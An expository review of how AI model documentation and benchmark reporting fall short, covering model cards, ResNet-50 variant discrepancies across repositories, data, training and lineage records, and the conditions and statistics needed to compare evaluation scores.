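Chae and colleagues studied cards and did not interview deployers, so their argument is about what deployers ought to know. The studies of users show much less demand for this information. None of the questions that Toma and colleagues matched to the template belonged under ethical considerations, and only three of the 12 people Jiang and colleagues interviewed raised security or privacy risks.

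Low demand is a poor reason to leave the information out. The people a deployed model might harm seldom choose it, and a deployer may not think to ask about a weakness until it has caused trouble. But low demand means that users will put little pressure on developers to fill in these fields, whereas they soon complain about a missing prompt format.

### Which facts matter at which step

The table matches information elements to the questions they answer. It treats integration, which means connecting a model to other software, as a separate step. The steps are partly a matter of judgement, because only the interviews with engineers covered the whole process of choosing a model.

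| Information element | Question it answers | Who most needs it | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, inputs and outputs | What does the model do? | Everyone, especially newcomers | Shortlisting |
| Suitable and unsuitable uses | Is it meant for a job like mine? | Analysts, deployers | Shortlisting |
| Licence and use policy | May I use it commercially or pass it on? | Companies, people who republish models | Shortlisting, deployment |
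| Size, memory and hardware | Can my machines run it? | Small teams, people who run models locally | Shortlisting, deployment |
| Base model and related versions | How does it differ from similar models? | Anyone choosing between variants | Shortlisting |
| Training data | Did it learn from data like mine, or from the very data I plan to use? | Engineers, scientists | Shortlisting, testing |
| Test results and test method | How well does it work, and on what? | Engineers, analysts | Shortlisting, testing |
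| Uncertainty estimates | Where is it likely to be wrong? | Scientists, users of their findings | Testing, deployment |
| Training code and settings | Can I reproduce or adapt it? | Engineers who fine-tune models | Testing, integration |
| Input format and example code | How do I load it, and what do I give it? | Engineers, newcomers | Testing, integration |
| Architecture, file format and frameworks | Will it work with my software? | Engineers | Integration |
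| Influence of other models; safety tests | What has it inherited, and how does it respond to misuse? | Deployers of open-weight models | Deployment |
| Version and maintenance | Has it changed, and who fixes it? | Teams whose products depend on it | Deployment |

A common structure is most useful for shortlisting, when people compare many models side by side. Several of the facts they need, such as the licence, size and base model, fit easily into short fields with fixed terms. They also need test results, which are much harder to make comparable.

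Users have usually chosen a model by the time they integrate it. They then need correct instructions for that model, and it matters little whether those instructions resemble the ones for other models. A repository could therefore require every developer to explain how to load their model without prescribing how to write the explanation.

### A short card or a full record

Newcomers want an answer within a minute, while engineers ask for training logs, scripts and hardware specifications. Adding detail for engineers can make a card worse for newcomers. All ten experts whom Crisan and colleagues interviewed found that the standard card had too much text to skim easily, yet it had far less detail than some deployers would want. The safety template that Chae and colleagues propose alone takes up several pages of tables and checkboxes.

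Chae and colleagues anticipate the objection that people ignore long disclosures, as they do privacy notices. They reply that people who work with open-weight models are more technically capable than ordinary consumers, although they accept that a template should not overwhelm its readers. Their reply is reasonable for the engineers in the interviews but weaker for the analysts, who used models at work and often could not tell what those models did.

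Crisan and colleagues built a prototype model card that opens with a short bulleted summary and lets readers click through to the technical details. It also defines terms, displays warnings and lets readers test the model on their own sentences. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand than the standard card. However, everyone saw the standard card first and then got a demonstration of the prototype, so practice and the demonstration may explain some of the improvement. Four analysts found the prototype overloaded, and some wanted the code and files that the standard card had offered.

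Layering looks like the best way to resolve the conflict, because a repository does not have to choose one audience. If each fact has its own field, a site can show the task, licence, size and main test result in a summary and keep everything else in the full record. Somebody still has to write the plain sentence about what the model does, or check it if software drafted it. As one of the experts insisted, a card should keep its interactive results visibly separate from its standardized content, because results from sentences that readers choose themselves are subjective.

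### Popularity as a substitute for quality

Almost everyone Jiang and colleagues interviewed considered popularity important. One took many downloads as a sign that a model was a good starting point, and another thought that popular models are usually maintained and that popularity can indicate quality. Popularity is also convenient to check, since the listing shows downloads for every model, while many cards have no test results.

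Popularity has some connection with documentation. In *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared the top 1,000 and bottom 1,000 of the site's 15,000 most popular models, and found that the top group had significantly more complete cards and metadata. They warn that this is only a correlation. Models may become popular because they perform well, and acquire better documentation because they are popular. In the surveys of cards, the link seems to vanish among the top few hundred models.

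Popularity is a much weaker guide to an individual model. SpanBERT, a language model, was the ninth most downloaded on Hugging Face when Jiang and colleagues examined the site, with 6.9 million downloads a month, but it had no model card. Downloads also don't closely track how often developers build on a model. On the trend line that Jones and colleagues fitted, a model with ten times the downloads of another has only about 40% more direct descendants.

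The ranking also changes quickly. About half of the 1,000 most-downloaded models had left the top 1,000 by the next snapshot. Over four snapshots, 2,535 different models appeared in the top 1,000, compared with 1,127 packages for npm, the JavaScript repository. A high rank is therefore weaker evidence of lasting usefulness for a model than for ordinary software.

None of these studies tested whether popular models perform better. A high download count does suggest that other people have managed to run a model, which is useful to know when half the alternatives come without instructions. But those people may have had different data, hardware and licence needs, and some probably chose the model because it was already popular. Users who sort by downloads will also tend to miss good new models.

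## Recording the algorithm, the data and the training

Someone who chooses a model by the description "ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet" could get any of several image classifiers that differ in accuracy, even though the description names the architecture and the dataset and implies the task. Keras, a library for building neural networks, lists one whose top guess is right for 74.9% of the ImageNet validation images. PyTorch's *resnet50* page lists older and newer weights, which score about 76% and 81%. Hugging Face's *ResNet-50 v1.5* card, for a copy under Microsoft's account, gives no score.

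A single conflicting fact shows that two packages differ, but showing that they are alike requires documentation of everything about the algorithm, the data and the training that could make a noticeable difference.

### Families and names

Xiu and colleagues grouped the models on TFHub and PyTorch Hub into families whose members share a task, an algorithm and a training dataset, but may differ in configuration, output size and preprocessing. They found 43 families on TFHub and 28 on PyTorch Hub. The largest, MobileNet V1 trained on ImageNet, had 32 members.

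ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 belong to one family and are numbered by how many layers they have. In Keras' listing, ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights and takes 58 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, while ResNet-152 has 60.4 million and takes 127. A user who knows only the family cannot tell whether the model will run fast enough on a given machine. Adding the configuration narrows the choice but does not fully identify the model. PyTorch's two sets of weights match on all of these properties and still perform differently, because training is not one of the properties that define a family.

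Developers often try to fit more information into a package's name. In *I see models being a whole other thing*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023) found 11 kinds of information in the names of Hugging Face packages, including the size, language, version and number of layers. Of the users they surveyed, 88% thought that model names differ from ordinary software package names, mainly because they carry more meaning. But nobody checks that a name matches the model. Meta called one model "nllb" because it had a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. Other developers usually use a new name only for a new architecture, so the name did not match the architecture in the package's metadata.

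### The same name in four repositories

In *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues measured how much identically named models differ. They chose four collections that had many image classifiers in common: TensorFlow Model Garden, ONNX Model Zoo, Keras Applications and Torchvision, PyTorch's image library. They found 36 architectures that at least two of these collections offered under the same name. They compared the accuracy each collection reported, counted the arithmetic operations each model needs, and inspected the models' structure in diagrams and source code.

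Top-1 accuracy figures were available for 35 of the architectures, and for 12 of those the highest and lowest figures differed by more than 0.96 points. The ten largest gaps ranged from 1.23 to 2.62 points. Keras reported 76.6% for ResNet-152 and Torchvision reported 78.31%, so Torchvision's smaller ResNet-101, at 77.37%, beat Keras' larger model. Users could not avoid the problem by using only one collection, because Torchvision had the most accurate version of 48% of its models and the least accurate version of 41%.

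Montes and colleagues used operation counts as a proxy for latency. The counts differed by more than 10% for eight architectures. Torchvision's SqueezeNet 1.0 needed 2.31 times as many operations as ONNX's, because ONNX had labelled version 1.1 as version 1.0. The ResNet V2 models in TensorFlow Model Garden needed over 85% more operations than the versions elsewhere that needed the fewest. They take images 299 pixels wide instead of 224, which alone means 78% more pixels.

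Some models also departed from the papers that introduced them. Torchvision's AlexNet had 64 filters in its first layer instead of 96 and lacked the original's normalization layers. Keras had changed ResNet V2 50 so that it used 3.49 billion operations, compared with 4.12 billion in ONNX's version. Keras still reported slightly higher accuracy, 76% against 75.81%. Such changes may well be improvements, but a user who expects the published design needs to know about them.

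The accuracy results are the weakest part of the study. Montes and colleagues used the collections' figures without rerunning the tests, so some of the gaps may come from differences in testing. Operation counts also don't account for memory and hardware, so they don't translate directly into waiting time. The findings about the mislabelled SqueezeNet and the larger input images don't depend on the accuracy figures or the operation counts, and fields for version and input size would have exposed both problems.

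### The algorithm

The algorithm record should start with the exact variant of the architecture. ResNet, for example, contains convolutions, layers that slide small filters across an image. Some of them halve the image's width and height by moving the filter two positions at a time. In the original design, the filter used for this step covers only one position, so it skips three quarters of its input. Version 1.5 instead uses a three-by-three filter, which covers the whole input. According to Hugging Face's model card, version 1.5 is about half a percentage point more accurate than the original and about 5% slower.

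PyTorch uses version 1.5 of ResNet. According to an older edition of Keras' *Applications* documentation, Keras' weights come from the repository of Kaiming He, ResNet's lead developer, so Keras presumably uses the original design. The difference in design could explain part of the 1.2-point gap between Keras' model and PyTorch's older weights, but a reader would need the training details to explain the rest.

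The number of parameters cannot be used to identify the variant, because changing how a filter moves adds no weights. The number can also differ between nearly identical networks. The same Keras documentation gives 25,636,712 parameters for ResNet-50, which is 79,680 more than PyTorch gives, or exactly three for each of the network's 26,560 normalized channels. For each channel, Keras counts two running averages that PyTorch stores but leaves out of its total, and adds one constant that PyTorch omits. A field for the number of parameters therefore needs a rule for counting them.

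A field for the amount of computation also needs a defined unit. PyTorch lists 4.09 "GFLOPS" (billions of floating-point operations) for ResNet-50. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k*, which describes a version from the image-model library timm, lists 4.1 "GMACs". A MAC is a multiplication followed by an addition, so counting the two separately would give about 8.2 billion operations. PyTorch evidently counts each pair as one. A reader who didn't know this might think that one model needs twice as much computation as the other.

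Neither number replaces a measured running time. In Keras's table, EfficientNetB0 has 5.3 million weights and ResNet50V2 has 25.6 million, but both take about 46 milliseconds per step on a CPU.

The input format needs the same precision. For a fully red pixel, with a red value of 255, PyTorch's instructions are to divide by 255, subtract a mean of 0.485 and divide by a standard deviation of 0.229:

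(255/255 − 0.485) / 0.229 ≈ 2.25

Keras' *ResNet models* page instead tells users to subtract the dataset's average without scaling, which gives about 255 − 124 = 131. Keras also reverses the order of the colours, so red comes last. A programmer who switched from one package to the other and kept the old preparation code would feed the model numbers almost 60 times too large or too small, with red and blue swapped. Preparation also differs slightly between PyTorch's two sets of weights, because photographs for the newer set should be resized to 232 pixels before cropping, not 256.

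The outputs differ as well. Keras' model returns a probability for each of the thousand categories by default, while the example code on Hugging Face's card returns raw scores that do not add up to one. Both produce the same kind of label, but a program that accepts a label only above 0.9 would not work correctly with raw scores.

Finally, the record should name the framework, its version and the code that defines the model. PyTorch's developers guarantee that newer versions can load weights saved without the rest of the model, but warn that a whole model saved with an older version may behave differently when loaded in a newer one.

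### The data

Hugging Face's ResNet-50 card describes the training data with the tag `imagenet-1k`, which every other package in this example could also use. A useful record also gives the dataset's edition and source, the split, the preprocessing and any filtering.

The split matters because repositories usually report accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are separate from its training images. A developer who trained on some of the validation images could still truthfully name ImageNet as the training data, but the model's score would be too high. Filtering raises a similar problem, since someone who removes blurred photographs or whole categories has in effect trained on a different dataset.

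Preprocessing can change the training images a great deal. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) presents three new recipes for training ResNet-50 on ImageNet. All three use Mixup, which blends two photographs, and CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph onto another, so the model learns partly from images that are not in ImageNet. One recipe also reduces the training images to 160 pixels. A repository could record such steps under data or under training, but it has to choose one so that readers comparing two packages find them in the same place.

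The origin of the data affects what users may do with the model. PyTorch warns that its models may have licence terms derived from their training datasets and leaves it to users to check whether they have permission to use them.

Model developers could link to the dataset's own page instead of repeating all this, but those pages have gaps too. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) examined 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository (UCI). It checked whether each download page answered a list of yes-or-no questions based mainly on an earlier proposal, *Datasheets for Datasets*.

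| Information about the dataset | Share of pages that have it |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have already used it | 95% |
| What a single example consists of | 92% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
| How its creators collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 39% |
| Recommended split | 31% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| What happens to older versions | 0% |

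Very few datasets had more than half of the listed information. The pages covered a dataset's purpose best and how it was made worst, though readers need to know how datasets were made to judge whether two with similar names are the same. The gaps in the last row are a particular problem for models, because if a dataset changes and its page does not explain what happened to the old version, a link from a model card may lead to data the model was not trained on.

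The gaps depended heavily on the repository. A recommended split appeared for 92% of the Hugging Face datasets but for no more than 12% of those on any other site. Every OpenML and UCI page had a licence, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to the sites' metadata, because information is usually present where a site has a place for it. This is some of the best evidence that a common structure can improve content as well as layout, though the study did not test what happens when a site adds a field.

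The study first appeared at a conference in 2023, so its figures date from that year or earlier, and Hugging Face has since grown enormously. The researchers looked only at the download page, so some of the missing facts may be in academic papers. They also recorded whether information was present, but not whether it was correct.

### The training

Wightman and colleagues treat a model's accuracy as a function of its architecture, training and random noise. Before their study, published ImageNet scores for the ordinary ResNet-50 ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%. They kept the architecture and dataset fixed and changed only the training. The table compares two earlier recipes with the shortest (A3) and longest (A1) of their own. An epoch is one pass through the training images, and the optimizer is the rule for adjusting the weights.

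| Setting | Original ResNet | PyTorch, older weights | A3 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 90 | 90 | 100 | 600 |
| Images per adjustment | 256 | 256 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | SGD with momentum | LAMB | LAMB |
| Width of training images (pixels) | 224 | 224 | 160 | 224 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 75.3% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 80.4% |

Hugging Face's card for ResNet-50 specifies version 1.5 and training images 224 pixels wide. This rules out the original ResNet and A3, but the card could still describe either PyTorch's older weights or A1, whose scores differ by 4.3 points. Recording the other settings in the table would not always be enough, because the first two recipes match on every setting in the table and their results still differ by 0.8 points. PyTorch's use of version 1.5 may explain some of that difference, but a reader could work this out only from the algorithm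 record.

The training record should first state whether the model started from random weights or an existing checkpoint, because a model that starts from a checkpoint has learned from all the data behind it as well as the data its developer lists. It should also list the hyperparameters, around 20 settings for ResNet-50, and the computing time. A1 took 110 hours on four graphics processors, and A3 took 15. A1's extra 2.3 points of accuracy took about seven times as much computing, which matters to anyone who wants to retrain the model on their own photographs.

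The record should also include when training stopped and which checkpoint the developer kept. Wightman and colleagues repeated one recipe 100 times with different random starting values to see how much luck affects the result, and always used the model from the end of training. They point out that picking the best of the last few checkpoints would be much like picking a lucky run. Two developers could follow the same recipe and publish different scores because one kept the last checkpoint and the other kept the best.

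The amount of detail needed depends on the purpose. A reader may need only the recipe's name and version to see that two models were trained differently, but would need far more to reproduce either one. Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, define reproducibility as an independent researcher's ability to get the same or reasonably similar results with the original data and set-up. The record should list the software libraries and graphics processors used, because both can introduce randomness of their own. Even then, a second run will rarely produce identical weights. Anyone who needs the exact model has to identify the weights file, for example by a fixed name such as PyTorch's `IMAGENET1K_V2`.

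Matching training records do not make a comparison of architectures fair. Wightman and colleagues found that a recipe designed for ResNet-50 could limit the accuracy of other models. ResNet-152 reached 81.8% accuracy with their middle recipe and 82.4% after they adjusted the settings to suit the larger network. A reader who saw identical recipes on two model cards might credit the architecture with a difference that comes from how well the recipe suited each model.

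### Models made from other models

A derivative model's record can be short if it points to the parent's. For example, PyTorch's compressed ResNet-50 was made by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. PyTorch lists the method, a link to the uncompressed weights, and an accuracy of 75.92%, which is 0.21 points below the parent's. Both models have the same number of parameters, so without the link and the method a reader could mistake one for the other.

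Other packages do this less fully. Lucid's *ResNet-50* has a generic name, but its page identifies the exact PyTorch weights that the developers converted to another format. The page for zeromodels' *resnet50_tv_in1k* names the parent model in timm and refers readers there for details. This works only while the parent's card stays online and describes the same weights, so the reference should include the parent's version. The ResNet team had not written a card, so Hugging Face staff wrote one for the copy under Microsoft's account. That card does not state who trained those weights or with what recipe. Microsoft's Azure catalogue carries the same text under the title *microsoft-resnet-50*, so it omits the same details.

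Many packages do not name the model they were derived from. *TensorDex* (2026), a study of storage for AI models, found no lineage information for 74.2% of the 2.75 million model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026, and for 54.3% of the most-downloaded fifth. These figures overstate the problem because models trained from scratch have no parent to name. But an empty field does not show whether the model has no parent or the developer omitted it, so developers need a way to enter "none". Recorded lineage may also be wrong, since users often copy metadata from other packages.

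A link alone also doesn't show what the developer did to the parent model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that 167,089 language models, or 52.7% of those studied, have no label for how they were derived. This matters because fine-tuning adds new training data and quantization usually does not. Laufer and colleagues describe a family tree that grew from one IBM model to 147 models over five generations. If the missing labels were spread at random, only about one in 20 chains of four links would be fully labelled. The true share may be higher, because a developer who labels one model probably labels others too.

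If a repository copied the parent's details into the child's record, the record would often be wrong. Across about 320,000 parent-child pairs, Laufer and colleagues found that the licence differed in 15% and the task in 23%. Models based on Google's Gemma, for instance, often have the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which lacks Gemma's restrictions on use, so some of these changes may breach the parent's terms. If the record gives the child's own licence and a link to the parent, users can at least see the conflict.

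A model's lineage should include any model whose outputs it was trained to imitate, as well as any whose weights it inherited. This kind of training, called distillation, copies no weights but may pass on the other model's mistakes.

### When developers withhold the training data

Suppose a company offers a ResNet-50 that it trained on its own private photographs and that scores 82% on ImageNet. Outsiders can compare its size, licence and input format with those of other ResNet-50 models, but they cannot tell whether the high score comes from a better training recipe, more photographs or photographs that also appear in the test set.

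Partial disclosure can narrow this down. Wightman and colleagues specify that they reached 80.4% without extra data or distillation, so a reader knows to compare that figure with models trained under the same restriction. A company could answer the same yes-or-no question without revealing a single photograph. Other facts can be useful without the data itself:

| What the developer discloses | What a reader can do with it |
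|---|---|
| Number of examples | Judge whether more data might explain a better score |
| Latest collection date | Rule out overlap with test data that nobody had created by then |
| Kinds of source, such as product photographs or satellite images | Judge whether the data resemble their own |
| Method and result of a search for test images in the training data | Judge how likely it is that overlap raised the score |
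| Share of examples from each group or region | Decide where to test the model most carefully |

Outsiders usually cannot verify these answers, and even together the answers would not let someone reproduce the model. They also have to be specific. Two developers could both write "publicly available images" and have almost no data in common, if one used ImageNet and the other used a billion pictures from social media.

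A record should also distinguish between data the developer withholds and data the developer does not know about. Someone who compresses another company's model may not know what data it was trained on. A user who sees "unknown" on the compressed model's card can try the original model's developer, but if the original card lists the data as "withheld", further searching is unlikely to help.

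## When two reported scores can be compared

The "accuracy" fields in two model cards can hold figures that measure different things. Xiu and colleagues, for example, found a mixture of top-1 and top-5 accuracy in the 2019 model stores. A model's top-5 accuracy can never be lower than its top-1 accuracy, since the five guesses include the first one. A classifier with 90% top-5 accuracy may therefore be worse than one with 80% top-1 accuracy.

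The stores also mixed ten-fold and two-fold cross-validation. The same training method will usually score lower under two-fold, because each model learns from less data. Both kinds of score are averages over several trained models, so neither is strictly the score of the single set of weights that a user downloads.

The name of a metric can hide a difference in the arithmetic. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, give the example of perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

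perplexity = e^(total prediction error / number of units)

Some test programs calculate scores per token (a piece into which a model splits text), and others per word. For Llama-2-7B, the same total error gives a score of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. For OPT-6.7B, the scores are 10.86 and 12.29. The per-word score is 61% higher for Llama but only 13% higher for OPT, so a reader can't convert one kind of score into the other with a fixed factor.

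### How the test set-up changes a language model's score

An image classifier returns a label, which a program can check directly. Testing a language model takes more steps because it returns text. The tester has to write a prompt, often with a few solved examples, and decide how long the reply may be. A program then has to find the answer in the reply. The software that handles these steps is called a harness.

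*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) varied parts of this process while keeping the weights and questions fixed. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) varied only the inference engine, the program that runs the model. The table gives the lowest and highest scores. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

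| What changed | Model and test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of the reply (8 to 1,024 tokens) | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.08% | 93.18% |
| Rule for finding the answer in the reply | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 54.59% | 90.37% |
| Prompt format and scoring method | Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 21.10% | 77.20% |
| Order of the same five solved examples | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 35.8% | 69.8% |
| Inference engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 61.87% | 78.47% |

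The eight-token limit cut off every reply, almost always before the answer. The second row is more troubling because Verma applied three extraction rules to the same stored replies. A rule that took the last number in each reply found 1,192 correct answers out of 1,319. A looser rule, which searched for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", found only 720, partly because it picked up intermediate steps in the calculation.

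The 21.10% MMLU score came from a method that looked for the answer letter at the very start of the reply, where the model's chat format did not reliably put it. The other three set-ups scored within two points of each other. In one comparison among them, the model scored 77.2% with no solved examples and 75.2% with five.

These are extreme cases, and several are plainly broken tests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what happens with published benchmarks. It audits eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten language models. One of them, the RedSage-Bench benchmark, ended each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the test cut it off and recorded empty replies. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before extracting the answer, raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.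 When Berriche and colleagues ran all eight benchmarks with standardized settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

Typical effects were much smaller. Among the eight models whose scores depended on the extraction rule, the median difference was 1.3 points, though the largest was 79.7. Pape and colleagues found that changing the engine did not change the order of their models in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, on which Qwen3 4B led DeepSeek's model by five questions with one engine and trailed it by one with another. A difference in conditions is thus most likely to reverse a ranking when two models have close scores, which is also when users most need the scores to choose between them.

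Agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps, also depend on software called a harness. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standardized harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. But *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organize scattered information, found average harness effects of no more than 0.7 points, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. The size of the harness's effect therefore can't be assumed in advance.

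### The matching rule

Two scores are comparable only when their evaluation conditions match. These conditions are everything besides the model that affects the score. The list below combines the nine settings that Berriche and colleagues standardized with others that mattered in the studies above.

| Condition | What both records need to give |
|---|---|
| Test data | Dataset, version, split, and any questions left out |
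| Input preparation | For images, resizing, cropping and scaling |
| Prompt | Instructions, chat format, and the number, choice and order of solved examples |
| Generation settings | Randomness ("temperature"), maximum length, stop sequences, number of attempts |
| Agent software | Harness, tools, and limits on steps or cost |
| Running the model | Inference engine, version and numerical precision |
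| Answer extraction | Exact rule, or the name and prompt of a model used as judge |
| Scoring | Metric, partial credit, treatment of equivalent answers |
| Invalid replies | Whether they count as wrong or drop out of the total |
| Aggregation | How the results of several tasks become one score |

Matched tests can use different settings, but the testers should choose them by the same rule. Each chat model has its own prompt format, for example, so testers can give each model the format its developer prescribes. Similarly, PyTorch's two sets of ResNet-50 weights take photographs of slightly different sizes. Identical settings can even be unfair. With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 51.55% on GSM8K when it answered directly, but only 8.4% with its reasoning mode on, because it used up all 256 tokens before giving an answer.

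Some differences in test conditions are harmless. When Verma raised the token limit from 1,024 to 4,096, only seven of 1,319 final answers changed, and accuracy fell from 93.25% to 93.18%. A reader can disregard a difference if a test has shown that it hardly affects the models being compared. Without such a test, it is safer to assume that the scores are not comparable.

The rule also depends on what the user wants to compare. Someone who plans to use Claude Code can reasonably compare it with a rival's model in the rival's own harness, because both are complete products, but the result would not show which model is better.

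### How much of a gap could be chance

Scores from matching conditions can still differ by luck, because a test contains only some of the questions that its authors could have asked. Suppose that two models answer 1,000 questions, and the first gets 82% right and the second 80%. If a reader knows only these averages, the usual method is to treat them as independent samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one set of questions to another:

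√(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0175, or 1.75 points

The two-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the first model is better.

Now suppose that both models answered the same questions, and that the developers published the result for each one:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
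|---|---|---|
| **First model right** | 770 | 50 |
| **First model wrong** | 30 | 150 |

The models did equally well on 920 questions, so the gap comes entirely from the other 80. For results paired in this way, the standard error is:

√((0.05 + 0.03 − 0.02²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.0089, or 0.89 points

The same gap is now about 2.2 standard errors, and equally good models would produce a gap that large only about 2.5% of the time. The difference is significant at the conventional 5% threshold.

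The averages alone could not have settled this. If the first model had correctly answered 120 questions that the second missed, and the second had correctly answered 100 that the first missed, the scores would still have been 82% and 80%, but the standard error would have been about 1.48 points and the gap inconclusive. A model card that gives only an average therefore omits information that another developer would need for a precise comparison.

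Published rankings often contain gaps that chance could explain. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models from a table in Meta's Llama 3 report. Although MMLU has 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Results for individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas had to treat the samples as independent. A paired test might have separated more of the models.

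Even paired results cannot always establish which model is better. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) applied a paired test to its own 413 questions and could separate only two of 12 pairs of neighbouring models in its ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 42.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.0%, but Opus beat GPT-5.5 on 52 questions and lost to it on 39, a split too even to rule out luck.

A stricter standard requires a test to have enough questions to detect a gap of the reported size 80% of the time. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that 11 of 40 comparisons on one public leaderboard failed this standard, as did four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten on another test, MMLU-Pro. The worked example would also fail, because it would need about 1,560 questions with paired results, or about 6,000 if the reader had only the average scores.

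All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. MGSM contains the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for one set of results rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. A record should therefore state how many questions there are and which ones are related.

Error bars do not correct for mismatched conditions. The 36-point difference between the scores from Verma's extraction rules would be statistically significant, even though the model and its replies were the same. Readers also cannot run a paired test later if the testers discard the result for each test item. In *AuditKIT* (2026), better extraction changed the ranking of three models on 100 sentences, but the researchers had not kept the result for each sentence and had to estimate significance from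 the averages.

### Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever already provides a common format for evaluation conditions. It consists of a schema for test results and a public collection of records that follow it. Each record describes one run of a test, with separate blocks for who ran it, which model they used and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and the scores. The score block includes whether a higher number is better, because 0.31 would be a good result on some measures of toxicity but a poor one on a programming test. An optional second file holds the prompt, reply and score for each question, which a paired comparison needs.

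Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for the output of three widely used harnesses, and contributors have added others for leaderboards. By May 2026, the collection had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

The schema has fields for the conditions under which a model was run, but it requires few fields, so that contributors can add old results with incomplete details. This makes the collection large but leaves many gaps. Averaged over the 31 source formats, the model's name is present in 100% of records, but the service that ran the model is present in only 27%, and the temperature and the maximum length are each present in only 23%. A few large sources dominate the collection, and when every result counts equally, the service is missing or unknown for 98% of results.

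Every Eval Ever also keeps conflicting results. Different testers have reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B because they used different harnesses. The collection stores both scores and the harness used for each. This is better than choosing one, because each may be the right score to compare with that of another model tested in the same way.

### Evaluation Cards

Few people would read such records directly. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a website that turns them into pages for each model and benchmark. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The results come from Every Eval Ever, and the benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a tool that uses a language model to write them from papers and repositories. Two public catalogues supply facts about the models, such as size and release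 date.

The site must first identify which records concern the same model and test. One source may list a model as "gpt-4" and another as "OpenAI GPT-4". The software looks for the exact name in a list of known aliases, then tries again without capitals and punctuation, then removes certain common endings. If all three steps fail, it keeps the original name and marks it for a person to review. It also splits combined results, so that a score for MMLU-Pro within a larger suite appears beside MMLU-Pro scores from elsewhere.

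Reuel and colleagues checked 200 model names, 200 metric names and 200 benchmark names by hand. The software was right for 98.3% of the models, 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. An error in a benchmark name can merge two different tests or split one in two. The software also deliberately groups some compressed versions with the original model, although compression can change a model's score. A controlled vocabulary that testers used from the start would avoid much of this guesswork.

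The site then shows readers four signals:

| Signal | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature and maximum length; for agents, also the harness, plan and limits |
| Completeness | What share of 28 fields about the benchmark has content |
| Provenance | Whether the model's developer or someone else reported the score, and which risks relate to the benchmark |
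| Comparability | Whether scores for one model on one test and metric differ by more than 5% of the metric's range |

A research view lists the missing fields and differing settings. A summary view gives the same warnings in plain language, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

The comparability signal compares several reports about one model, whereas someone choosing a model wants to compare two models. It is also based on scores rather than test conditions, so it misses different set-ups that happen to give similar results. The 5% threshold doesn't account for the size of the test. It corresponds to about eight questions on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, and about 600 on MMLU-Pro.

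The main finding is that 96.5% of results lack at least one of the fields that the reproducibility signal requires. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic fields, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. The signal requires only two settings in most cases and omits the extraction rule and the engine, so the remaining 3.5% of results may also lack conditions that matter.

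The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the 28 fields, or three. This is partly because the Auto-BenchmarkCards software has so far described only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description had an average of 93% of the fields, and the rest had 11%. The papers for the undescribed benchmarks may contain much of the missing information.

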